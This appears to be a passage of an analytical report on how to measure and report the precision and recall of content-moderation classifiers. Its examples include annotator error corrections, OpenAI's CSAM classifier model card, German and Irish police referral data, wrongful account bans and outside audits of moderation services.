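The saving depends on how many of the missed violations the second classifier scores highly. If 1,000 of a million posts are unlawful and 800 of those are in the top-scoring tenth, the best plan is to label about 19,000 posts from that tenth and 29,000 from the rest. Those 48,000 labels are half as many as random sampling would need for the same precision. If the second classifier misses the same kinds of violations as the filter, it will not rank them highly and the saving will be smaller.

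In a simulation on the news-site comments, the best version of the method also needed about half as many labels as random sampling. Wei and colleagues then applied it to personal attacks on six Reddit forums, where it reduced the labels needed by 15% to 42%. On r/politics, 7% of visible comments were personal attacks, and the moderators had removed no more than about 10% of all attacks. On r/legaladvice, 1.5% of visible comments were attacks, and the moderators had removed at most 84% of all attacks. These recall figures are upper limits because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and counted every one as a personal attack. The moderators of r/legaladvice also removed many comments for being off topic, which probably inflated their figure.

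Very rare violations are harder to measure because the pilot samples may not contain any. In the example above, 0.8% of posts in the top tenth are unlawful, so a pilot sample of 50 posts from that group would contain none about two thirds of the time. Wei and colleagues found that larger pilot samples help when violations are rare, but that splitting the posts into more groups does not.

They chose personal attacks partly because people can identify them consistently. They warn regulators that measuring recall on illegal content is feasible only if someone can turn the legal definition into clear instructions for annotators. Even then, annotators may disagree about the vaguest element, as the German studies of incitement to hatred show.

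### When a sample contains no violations

A company that cannot afford 96,000 labels can still estimate an upper limit on how many violations it has missed. If a share *p* of posts are unlawful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If annotators find no violations in 3,000 random posts, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 posts are unlawful.

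The same result puts a lower limit on recall. If the filter correctly removed 9,000 posts and left up a million, finding no violations in a random sample of 3,000 of the posts left up suggests that it missed at most about 1,000, so its recall is at least 90%. But if it correctly removed 100 posts, the same sample shows only that recall is at least 9%.

A clean sample is likely only when the true share is well below the limit the company hopes to prove. A sample of 3,000 is clean about 74% of the time if the true share is 1 in 10,000, but only 5% of the time if it is 1 in 1,000. The posts must also be a random sample of the filter's real traffic. Three thousand examples that a developer collected by hand give no limit on the rate among users' posts, and a company that keeps drawing new samples until one is clean has proved nothing.

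The rule also assumes that annotators recognise every violation they see, which they cannot do when 17-year-olds look like adults.

### How annotators' mistakes swamp a rare category

When violations are rare, annotators who mislabel even a small share of lawful posts can make a classifier's recall look much lower than it is. In a set of 100,000 posts, 100 of them unlawful, annotators might recognise all 100 but wrongly mark 1% of the lawful posts as unlawful. They would then report 1,099 violations, 999 of them mistakenly. A classifier that caught 90 of the real violations and flagged nothing else would have a measured recall of about 8%, although its true recall is 90%.

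As the filter improves, the annotators' false alarms increasingly outnumber the real violations they find. If only one in 10,000 of the posts left after filtering is unlawful, the same annotators would wrongly flag about 100 lawful posts for every real violation they found. Stratified sampling does not remove these mistakes, because it treats the annotators' labels as correct.

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem with rare diseases. Let *a* be the share of posts that annotators mark as unlawful, *s* the share of unlawful posts that they recognise, and *f* the share of lawful posts that they wrongly mark. The estimated true share is

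*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, *a* is 1.099%, *f* is 1% and *s* is 100%, so the formula gives the correct answer of 0.1%. But it works only if someone knows *f* almost exactly:

| Assumed share of lawful posts wrongly marked | Corrected share of unlawful posts |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.1% | slightly below zero |

To measure an *f* of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, a company would need to test its annotators on about 38,000 posts that it knew to be lawful. For a vague standard, that would take tens of thousands of authoritative rulings, but courts decide few cases about posts, and most of those cases are unusual. For a hidden fact such as age, the company would need documents showing the ages of people in ordinary uploads, which it rarely has. The most it can honestly do is try a range of plausible values and report the resulting range,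 which here is between 0% and 0.2% of posts being unlawful.

The formula also corrects only the total, without identifying which labels are wrong. To correct recall as well, a company would have to know whether the classifier and the annotators make mistakes on the same posts. They often will if the classifier learned from similar annotators. The classifier's mistakes then match the annotators' labels and are counted as correct, so the classifier looks better than it is.

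A second check works better in practice. If other annotators review the 1,099 reported violations and again mistake 1% of the lawful posts for violations, only about ten false alarms remain alongside the 100 real violations. This assumes that the second group's mistakes are independent of the first group's. An adult who looks 16 to one reviewer will probably look 16 to the next, so a second review removes few errors in such posts. Reviewing only the reported violations also cannot recover violations the first group missed.

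### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Correcting mistakes makes sense only if each post has a right answer. When careful people disagree about a vague standard, a classifier cannot agree with all of them. Suppose five annotators label 100 posts, agree on 80 and split three to two on the other 20. A classifier that gives one answer per post can agree with a randomly chosen annotator at most 92% of the time. It reaches that rate by always matching the majority, because it then agrees with the annotator on all of the 80 and on an average of 12 of the other 20.

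The ceiling can be much lower for precision and recall, because disputes about a rare category mostly concern the few posts that might belong to it. Divide the same 100 posts like this:

| Posts | Votes for "unlawful" on each post | Number of posts | Decision of a classifier that matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unlawful | 5 of 5 | 2 | Flag |
| Disputed, majority says unlawful | 3 of 5 | 5 | Flag |
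| Disputed, majority says lawful | 2 of 5 | 15 | Leave up |
| Clearly lawful | 0 of 5 | 78 | Leave up |

If every vote counts as a reference label, the classifier's recall is 45%, because only 25 of the annotators' 55 votes for "unlawful" concern posts that it flags. Its precision is 71%, because 10 of the 35 votes on the flagged posts are for "lawful". Overall agreement is still 92%.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured such ceilings on real data. They first had to separate lasting disagreement from slips, because a person who sees the same comment twice may answer differently. They defined an annotator's primary label as the one that the person would give most often if asked repeatedly. If each answer has a chance *q* of differing from the primary label, two answers from the same person differ with probability

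*r* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Some datasets include repeated questions, so researchers can measure *r*, the rate at which annotators contradict themselves, and solve for *q*, the chance that an answer is a slip. Among comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes *q* about 18%. To correct for these slips when there are two possible answers, researchers replace each vote share *v* with (*v* − *q*) / (1 − 2*q*), so a split of 60 to 40 becomes about 65 to 35. They then score the classifier against each annotator's estimated primary label instead of the majority label.

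"The Disagreement Deconvolution" measures classifiers against each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. On 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had collected to train toxicity filters, a classifier that always matched the majority label had a precision of 77% and a recall of 49% by this measure. A real toxicity model from that period had a recall of 83% against majority labels and 50% against primary labels. The highest possible accuracy was 79.5% for rating adult content on web pages, compared with 99.7% for identifying which meaning of a word a sentence used.

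The toxicity model is outdated, but the ceilings come from the annotators' disagreement, so better models cannot exceed them. Clearer instructions or a different group of annotators could raise or lower them. The figures also depend on how the researchers estimated slips. The recall ceiling for toxicity was 62% with a second method, which predicts annotators' answers from those of similar annotators, and 41% with no correction for slips. Gordon and colleagues checked the first method on comments that some annotators had each rated at least three times. It moved measured accuracy 27% of the way towards the figure based on those annotators' usual answers, so it removes only part of the noise.

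The ceiling on accuracy applies if a single judge will decide the case, but not if the legal standard is what most people in a community think, because a classifier that always matches that majority makes no mistakes.

### Checking an automated judge

Human labelling is expensive, so companies have a strong reason to use a language model for the reference labels. Wei and colleagues insist on human labels for official reports, because a model's own errors would bias the result. A company that uses a model anyway has to check it against people, usually by asking them for one answer per item and counting how often the model agrees.

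*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing the model that agrees most often with human labels can favour the wrong model when more than one answer is defensible. For example, suppose 70 of 100 posts have a clear answer and 30 could reasonably go either way, but people who have to choose call all 30 lawful. Model A calls the 30 unlawful and gets all 70 clear posts right, so it agrees with people on 70% of posts. Model B calls the 30 lawful but gets 20 clear posts wrong, so it agrees on 80%. Model B is therefore selected, although it made 20 indefensible decisions and model A made none.

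Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. They compared the two approaches on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Models chosen using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than models chosen using the fuller answers. The paper's first version proves that a developer can't reconstruct the fuller answers from forced choices unless the instructions leave only one reasonable answer for every item.

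The same version includes simulations of how many people should rate each item. With one rating per item, 30% of decisions to allow or remove content differed from those based on the whole simulated population. Three ratings per item improved the choice of model more than any other change the researchers tried. One rating per item under clear instructions worked as well as three under unclear ones. The simulated raters held randomly generated views, so the 30% figure would probably be much lower on real traffic, where most posts are obviously harmless.

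Accepting several answers also has drawbacks. A developer could improve a model's score by writing instructions so vague that almost any answer seems reasonable. And a court has to choose one outcome, even if both were defensible beforehand.

Accepting more than one label as correct does not suit items that turn on a hidden fact. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* treats missing context, such as a speaker's unknown intent, and poorly defined concepts as two reasons an item may have no single correct answer. That is reasonable for an evaluator who has only the text. But if an evaluator accepts both "minor" and "adult" for a photograph of a woman who might be 17 or 19, a classifier that gets her age group wrong will be marked correct. Without outside evidence, evaluators should exclude such items from their accuracy figures and report how many they excluded.

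### What a report should state

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without four further pieces of information.

The report should say who the annotators were, how many judged each item and what instructions they followed, because the same classifier can look good or bad depending on who labels the data. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* examined content that Jigsaw's Perspective filter had rated 90% likely to be toxic, and only 50% of participants agreed. The report should also say whether the labels apply the law or the platform's own terms, since a filter may apply one accurately and the other poorly.

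Readers need to know whether the test sampled from all visible posts, reported posts or views, what period it covered, and how many violations the annotators found. A recall figure based on six missed violations is very imprecise. If a company can afford only a small sample, it can publish the limit from the rule of three.

An evaluation should report precision and recall at the threshold in use. If moderators review content that scores within a certain band, the platform needs separate figures for automatic deletions. Otherwise the moderators' corrections will make the classifier look more precise than it is.

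Evaluators can report clear and contested cases separately. Suppose five lawyers check 1,000 random posts that a filter removed. They all find 600 unlawful and 150 lawful, and they split on 250. Precision on the clear cases is 80%. For all 1,000 posts, it is 60% if none of the contested posts count as unlawful and 85% if all of them do. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, which is about three percentage points, but would not narrow the gap between 60% and 85%. A larger panel will also classify more posts as contested. If 90% of lawyers would call a post unlawful, a panel of three will be unanimous 73% of the time, but a panel of ten only 35% of the time.

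Companies may object that this is expensive and that detailed figures help people evade filters. Wei and colleagues take the expense seriously because EU law also protects the freedom to conduct a business, and they propose stratified sampling to address it. The worry about evasion applies most to recall in narrow categories, where abusers could learn from a low figure which material the filter tends to miss. A company could give those figures to the regulator in confidence. It has less reason to withhold precision, which mainly shows how often the filter removes lawful posts.

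## Records from classifiers in use

Companies know the most about how their filters perform, but they choose what to measure and publish. Police forces see only the items reported to them, and journalists hear mainly from users who say they were wrongly flagged. Each source covers a different selection of a filter's decisions, so a percentage from one source can be mistaken for the filter's error rate. Much of the public record concerns CSAM, partly because US law requires companies to report it when they find it.

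### OpenAI's tests of its CSAM classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier that detects CSAM in images. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model, what it is for and where it performs badly. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer had published one for a CSAM classifier before. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, worked with OpenAI on the launch. Organisations approved by OpenAI can use the classifier for free, but they must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports.

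The classifier estimates the likelihood that an image contains abuse, so it can find new images that match no known hash. A separate signal indicates whether the suspected material may be AI-generated. This could help investigators looking for a child to rescue, but they might take longer to reach a real photograph wrongly flagged as AI-generated.

OpenAI complained in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that US law forbids developers to test AI models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, and that this makes safeguards harder to validate. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and evaluate the new classifier on material from past cases, to which access is tightly controlled.

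Material from past cases is useful because someone has already judged it to be abusive, so an evaluator can count how many of the images the classifier misses. But every image in the collection is there because a person or a tool found it. If existing tools rarely find a certain kind of image, the collection will contain few examples of it, and recall on the collection will be higher than recall on everything that people upload.

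OpenAI therefore ran offline tests on a fixed set of labelled images and online tests on real uploads. Precision can differ greatly between the two because abusive images are far rarer among real uploads than in a test set (see the theory section). ROOST praises the card for explaining this, since an organisation that planned its review team around the offline figure could hire far too few people.

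In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

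Neither figure reveals how many flags are wrong. The two invented platforms below would both report a 48% reduction:

| | Images flagged | Abusive images among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A, old tool | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Platform A, new tool | 520 | 20 | 4% |
| Platform B, old tool | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Platform B, new tool | 520 | 500 | 96% |

Reviewers on platform A would still look at 500 lawful images to find 20 abusive ones. Platform B could almost do without reviewers, but it should probably keep them because a mistaken report to the police is serious.

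The comparison doesn't give recall either, because it counts only the abusive images that the tools found. Two tools that each find 100 images may have only 80 in common, in which case switching to the new tool gains 20 images and loses 20 others. A platform that already has another classifier could run both for a while to measure the overlap. The company's 2025 post mentions a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, so that is probably the tool it compared with.

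Even so, it makes sense to compare the tools by how many flags each needs to find about the same number of abusive images. Two classifiers can use different scales, so a score of 0.8 from one may correspond to 0.95 from the other, and comparing them at the same threshold would mean little. Organisations that adopt the classifier still have to set a threshold for their own traffic, and Rodriguez and colleagues say the card describes the trade-off between precision and recall in enough detail to help.

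Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Newsroom America gives one result from each, and the results measure different things.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image-generating models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Roughly precision, but only for high scores |
| invideo AI, which makes video software | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to a penalty |
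| SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of material |

The classifier's error rate can't be inferred from the 28% of flags that fal's reviewers didn't confirm or the 75% of cases at invideo AI that didn't lead to a ban. Fal's reviewers were confirming new CSAM, so the 28% might include known images as well as lawful ones. They would presumably confirm a smaller share of flags with lower scores. At invideo AI, the share of bans depends on the company's rules and on how much evidence it requires before closing an account. The uncertainty around fal's 72% also depends on how many flags its reviewers checked. With 50 flags, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 84%, and with 5,000 it would run from 71% to 73%.

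### Differences between groups of children

The most troubling result in the card is that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged "Black" and 10% to 16% of those in the other groups, which made an abusive image tagged "Black" two and a half to four times as likely to be missed as one from another group.

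Rodriguez and colleagues warn that these children could be less protected if the test set resembles real life. They also point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. A tag groups children who may look quite different to a classifier, and it may not suit images from other countries.

The gap may exist because the training data contain too few images tagged as Black, or because the photographs with that tag are darker or of lower quality. The groups may also differ in age. ROOST reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, so if those children made up a larger share of the images tagged as Black, age would account for part of the gap. Measuring recall for each combination of age and race would show how much, if each combination contained enough images.

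The weakness on young children is surprising, because the police employees in Kloess and colleagues' study found young children the easiest to recognise. Perhaps nudity is a poor clue at that age, since innocent photographs of babies often show it too. A platform can't assume that its classifier will make mistakes on the same images that human reviewers find difficult.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missed images but increase false positives for every group. Lowering it only for images of Black children would produce fewer extra flags, but the system would first have to guess each child's race. Better training data would avoid the choice between these two options.

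Other developers do not publish comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers are better or worse. A company that publishes a recall of 61% invites criticism that its competitors avoid by publishing nothing, which ROOST calls a "tragedy of first movers". Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps elsewhere, because researchers have found them in other moderation tools. They add that classifiers trained on the UK's police database may behave quite differently.

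Both commentaries are favourable, but they are not independent of each other. Camille François of ROOST, which was a launch partner, co-wrote the Tech Policy Press article with four others. That is a reason to discount the praise a little, but less of a reason to doubt the recall figures, since OpenAI had no commercial interest in making them so unequal.

ROOST also notes that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. ROOST wants shared, independent benchmarks for CSAM detection, which do not exist yet. All the published figures for the classifier so far come from OpenAI and the companies it chose as testers.

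### Training on real abuse images or on substitutes

Few developers can use verified abuse images as OpenAI did. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes the alternative of combining two models that can be trained without such images. One detects nudity and the other estimates age, and the system treats an image as possible CSAM if it appears to show a naked child.

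Combining a nudity model with an age model misses abusive images in which either nudity or the child's age is hard to detect. The age model has little information if the child's face is out of view, and the nudity model may miss an image in which the child is partly dressed. A model trained on real CSAM can learn other signs of abuse. Requiring both models to flag an image also means that the combination misses any image that either model misses. If the nudity model flags 90% of abusive images and the age model flags 80%, and their errors are independent, the combination catches only 72%.

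A lawful photograph of a toddler in the bath contains both nudity and a child, so a nudity detector combined with a child detector would flag it even if both were accurate. Neither assesses whether the image is indecent. A classifier trained on real CSAM can learn to distinguish abuse images from lawful ones, but only if its developers also train it on many ordinary family photographs labelled as lawful. Otherwise, it too may learn to treat any image of a naked child as abuse.

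Developers using the indirect method do not need to possess illegal material. Outsiders can test the nudity model and the age model separately on lawful images, as NIST does for age estimation, and can usually tell which model caused a mistake. By contrast, a classifier trained on real illegal images gives a single score, and almost nobody outside a few organisations can lawfully repeat its tests.

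Both methods are likely to miss older teenagers, because the ages attached to verified images are often analysts' estimates too. A fair comparison would require running both methods on the same abusive and lawful images, which only an organisation with legal access to CSAM could do.

### What police find in the reports

When a US company reports suspected CSAM, NCMEC passes the report to the police in the country concerned. In Germany it goes to the federal criminal police, the BKA. According to BKA material, its staff check whether the content is criminally relevant, work out which region is responsible, and then pass the case to the local police.

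Germany's interior ministry (BMI), federal criminal police (BKA) and federal commissioner for child sexual abuse (UBSKM) published the result of the first step for 2024 (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). A Bundestag paper (2025) also gives the number of relevant reports for 2023.

| Year | Reports from NCMEC | Criminally relevant in Germany | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 49.6% |
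| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 51.7% |

In 2024, BKA staff found that 99,375 reports, or 48%, were not criminally relevant. Opponents of automatic scanning have cited this as evidence that nearly half of the alarms are false. The figure is a serious matter for people whose private pictures a police officer looked at without good reason. But it doesn't measure how often a classifier was wrong, because a report can be criminally irrelevant under German law for several reasons.

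| Why a report may not be relevant | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The filter or a reviewer made a mistake | A holiday photograph of a child on a beach | A more accurate classifier or a better check |
| The law differs between countries | A drawing that is illegal to possess elsewhere but not in Germany | Sorting by the user's country before reporting |
| The company's rules go further than the law | A sexualised but lawful picture of a clothed teenager | Separate labels for breaking the rules and breaking the law |
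| A fact is missing | A person who might be 17 or 19 | Evidence from outside the image |

Drawings illustrate the effect of national law. In Germany, possessing child pornography is a crime only if it shows a real or realistic event, so the police may have no case against someone who merely has a cartoon. A classifier that does well on SafetyKit's test of drawings and animations could therefore lead to more reports that the BKA has to discard, even though it is working as its developers intended.

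The German totals also do not separate reports to NCMEC that began with a classifier's flag from those that began with a hash match or a complaint from another user. Many companies have people check an image before reporting it, so the BKA may never see some of the classifier's false positives. The share of irrelevant reports can therefore be higher or lower than the share of the classifier's flags that are wrong.

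The number of reports can differ from the number of images or offenders. OpenAI, for example, explains in its figures for the first half of 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content. If thousands of people forward one tasteless but lawful video, the police may receive thousands of irrelevant reports because of a single mistaken judgement.

The number that led to further action is smaller still. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said that the BKA passed about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities. That is about one case for every 13 reports. The other reports were not necessarily false alarms, because one case may combine several reports and a report of a genuine offence may contain nothing that leads to a suspect.

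The error rate calculated from Irish police records depends on which referrals are counted as errors. The police told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, that they had received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. They had confirmed 852 of these (20%) as CSAM and counted 471 (11%) as false positives. More than two thirds of the referrals were in neither group. Counting every unconfirmed referral as an error gives an error rate of 80%, while counting only the false positives identified by the police gives 11%. An older Swiss estimate that about 80% of such reports were not criminally relevant has the same weakness, because it doesn't separate filter mistakes from differences in law.

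American law penalises a company that knowingly fails to report apparent CSAM, and largely protects one that reports a lawful image in good faith. False positives mostly burden users and the police. Companies therefore have a reason to set a low threshold and report doubtful images, even if their classifiers are excellent.

The BKA could learn much more by recording why its staff reject each report. A random sample of 1,000 rejected reports would be enough to estimate each cause's share to within about three percentage points. The BKA could then tell a company that sends many mistaken flags to improve its filter, and one that reports many drawings legal in Germany to sort its reports by country.

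None of these police records can show how much abuse the filters miss. ROOST notes that a small group of companies submits the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of others report little or nothing. It warns that reports may rise as better tools spread, even if abuse stays the same. German reports more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, from 55,635 to 205,728, and better detection may explain some of that increase.

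### Error data under the EU's temporary scanning rules

EU privacy rules would normally stop a messaging service from scanning private messages, so in 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption. Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* explains that the exemption let services such as messaging, webmail and internet telephony voluntarily look for child sexual abuse under certain conditions. One condition was that they publish yearly reports with the number and ratio of false positives for each technology.

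In December 2023, the European Commission reviewed the first reports, which should have provided the best public record of errors in Europe. It found the data too incomplete and inconsistent to settle whether the scanning was proportionate. Providers had collected different figures and presented them in different ways.

A ratio of errors can mean several things. Suppose a service scans a billion messages and flags 10,000. Its reviewers reject 2,000 of the flags, and users later succeed in overturning 100 of the remaining 8,000 decisions. The service could report any of these error rates:

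- 20%, the share of flags that reviewers rejected
- 1.25%, the share of confirmed decisions that users overturned
- 0.0002%, the share of all scanned messages that the software wrongly flagged

All three figures describe the same service. Reviewers can see from the 20% how much of their work concerns lawful messages, and users can see from the 0.0002% how likely a single message is to cause trouble. The 1.25% depends heavily on how many people appeal. A regulator who wants to compare services has to specify which figure the services must report.

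The exemption has since lapsed and returned. The European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that members rejected an extension on 26 March 2026 by 311 votes to 228, and that the rules expired on 3 April. In June, the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a new text, *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2026), based on the expired regulation. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the Council then renewed the rules until 2028, and that talks on a permanent law continue.

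The interruption will make the 2026 figures hard to interpret, because any service that stopped scanning in April would have found fewer abusive images, however many its users were sending. In December 2020, a change in EU privacy rules led Facebook to stop scanning messages in Europe, and NCMEC recorded 58% fewer reports about the EU over the next 18 weeks. Abuse is unlikely to have fallen that much, so a drop in reports during 2026 would be poor evidence that offenders had become less active.

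### How many deleted comments were lawful

Vague standards such as incitement to hatred have no equivalent of NCMEC, so researchers have to study which content disappears from platforms. For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, collected comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, recorded which comments disappeared, and had legal experts judge whether those comments broke national law.

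The share of deleted comments that were lawful ranged from 87.5% on YouTube in France to 99.7% on Facebook in Germany. More than half of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, with no attack on anyone and no abusive language.

The study is good evidence that many legal comments are deleted in these countries. It is much weaker evidence about classifiers, because the researchers could not see whether a comment had been deleted by the platform's software, a moderator, the owner of the page or the person who wrote it. If someone deletes their own legal comment because of a spelling mistake, that adds to the share of deleted comments that were legal.

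Platforms also ban many things that the law permits, such as spam, insults and nudity. Almost all the comments deleted by a spam filter that made no mistakes would be lawful. In Wagner and colleagues' German study, about 96% of the posts that moderators deleted were lawful.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the platform says it is doing. If it tells users that it removes comments to comply with the law, the finding that 99.7% of the removed comments were lawful suggests that it removes far too much. If it is enforcing its own rules, what matters is whether the comments broke those rules, which the think tank did not examine. Critics can still object that the rules are too strict, but a more accurate classifier would only enforce them more thoroughly.

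The study also can't show how likely a lawful comment is to be deleted, or how many unlawful comments stayed up. A platform could reduce the share of lawful comments among its deletions by deleting fewer comments overall, or by catching more of the unlawful comments it misses.

### People whom filters wrongly accused

Individual cases contain detail that totals leave out. Kashmir Hill reported the best-known case in *The New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to review before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered, but the father's phone had automatically copied the pictures to his Google account.

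Two days later Google disabled the account. The father lost his email, his family photographs and his phone number, which he had through Google's mobile service. He appealed and explained about the infection, but Google rejected the appeal. It had also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, messages, location history and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still did not restore the account.

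The photographs were new and could not have matched a hash of a known image, so Google's software had to judge them by their content. A person at the company then reviewed them. Google said its reviewers saw no rash or redness. They were looking for evidence of a medical purpose in the picture, where it may not have been visible. That evidence was in the messages between the family and the doctor's office, which the police could read.

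Google later searched the account and also found a video of a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. The father could not remember the video but thought it sounded like an innocent family moment. Who the people were and why someone had filmed them mattered here too.

A useful appeal would have let the reviewer consider evidence from outside the image, such as a message from the doctor or the result of the police investigation. Accepting such evidence is risky because an abuser could forge a letter or falsely claim that an image was medical. But a company can check a letter with the clinic, and the police were able to confirm the father's explanation.

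A company could also treat reporting a user and punishing them as separate decisions. US law required Google to report what looked like CSAM, but it did not require a permanent ban after the police had cleared the father. Newsroom America describes a more gradual approach in ChatGPT. When a user tries to find abusive material, OpenAI now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure or a report to the authorities. This limits the harm from a first mistake, because a social worker whose question is misclassified loses access for a day and does not lose years of email.

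In July 2025, the BBC reported on three users whom Instagram had wrongly banned, accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. They denied the accusation and described the distress it caused. Instagram's owner, Meta, restored their accounts after the BBC contacted its press office. More than 100 others told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, and over 27,000 people signed a petition that blamed its automated moderation and appeals. Meta acknowledged a mistake that had affected Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

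The three got their accounts back after a journalist intervened, which suggests that the ordinary appeals process had failed them. Their reinstatement doesn't show why they were banned. A classifier might have misclassified a photograph, a hash list might have contained a lawful image, or someone else might have used the account. A user who doesn't know which post led to the ban can't supply the fact that would correct the mistake.

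News reports don't show how common such mistakes are either. Hill's article described a second father, in Texas, who had the same experience with Google, and reported that Google had disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. Two known mistakes would fit an error rate of 0.001%, or about three accounts. They would also fit a rate of 1%, or 2,700 accounts, if nearly everyone affected kept quiet, as people accused of this have strong reason to do. Reports can also overstate the number of mistakes, because some people who contact journalists may be guilty, and a petition doesn't show how many of its signers Meta banned by mistake.

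Official totals can count these mistakes as successes. Hill found that the sons of both fathers were among the potential new victims NCMEC had alerted the authorities about.

Companies often count successful appeals, but these counts can be just as misleading. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts and 500 of the bans are mistakes. If 200 of the 500 people appeal, and reviewers who see only the image restore 50 accounts, the company has reversed 0.5% of its bans while the true error rate is 5%. A stricter appeals process would make the reported figure look even better. To estimate the true rate, the company would have to randomly sample all its bans, including uncontested ones, and look for outside evidence about each one.

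## Outside audits

Appeals and police records cover only the decisions someone challenged or reported. An outside auditor, who does not run the filter, can choose which decisions to test but needs access to the filter, the company's records or suitable test material. Four audit designs differ mainly in which of these the auditor has.

| Design | What the auditor can use | What it can establish | What it usually misses |
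|---|---|---|---|
| Testing from outside | The same inputs and outputs as any customer or user | How a service treats the chosen test items | Error rates on real traffic |
| Audit required by law | Staff, documents and internal systems | Whether the company follows its procedures | Whether individual decisions were right |
| Test by the holder of restricted data | Material that others may not possess or see | How several classifiers perform on the same material | Whether outsiders would accept the labels |
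| Audit of process | Labelling instructions, annotator records, threshold decisions and appeals | Who made each choice, and sometimes that a target was missed | Whether the filter works well |

### Testing a service from outside

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. They used four existing datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the results for two of them. Civil Comments consists of long comments with mostly open abuse, while much of the hatred in the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) is implied.

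| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

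The tests date from March to August 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's services. Customers would have seen different results even at the time. About 92% of the Civil Comments texts that Amazon's service flagged were hateful, but with the same error rates, only 11% of flagged comments would be hateful on a site where 1% of all comments are.

Some of the errors came from the threshold. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implied hatred, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. But it gave the hateful text the higher score in 83% of random pairs of one hateful and one harmless text, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. Jigsaw had reported 97% to 99% on this ranking measure for its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues also got 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had published, but between 70% and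 83% on the other three datasets.

In one experiment that needed no reference labels, auditors replaced the name of a majority group in a sentence with the name of a minority and compared the scores. Using the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test doesn't require an agreed definition of hate speech, because a neutral sentence should not score higher for mentioning gay people.

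The researchers also read about 2,000 of the services' apparent mistakes. Among the texts that OpenAI's service had supposedly missed, they thought 12% were not hateful and could not decide about another 18%. A substantial share of the apparent errors were therefore disputes over labels, even though the researchers had tried to use only texts on which annotators agreed.

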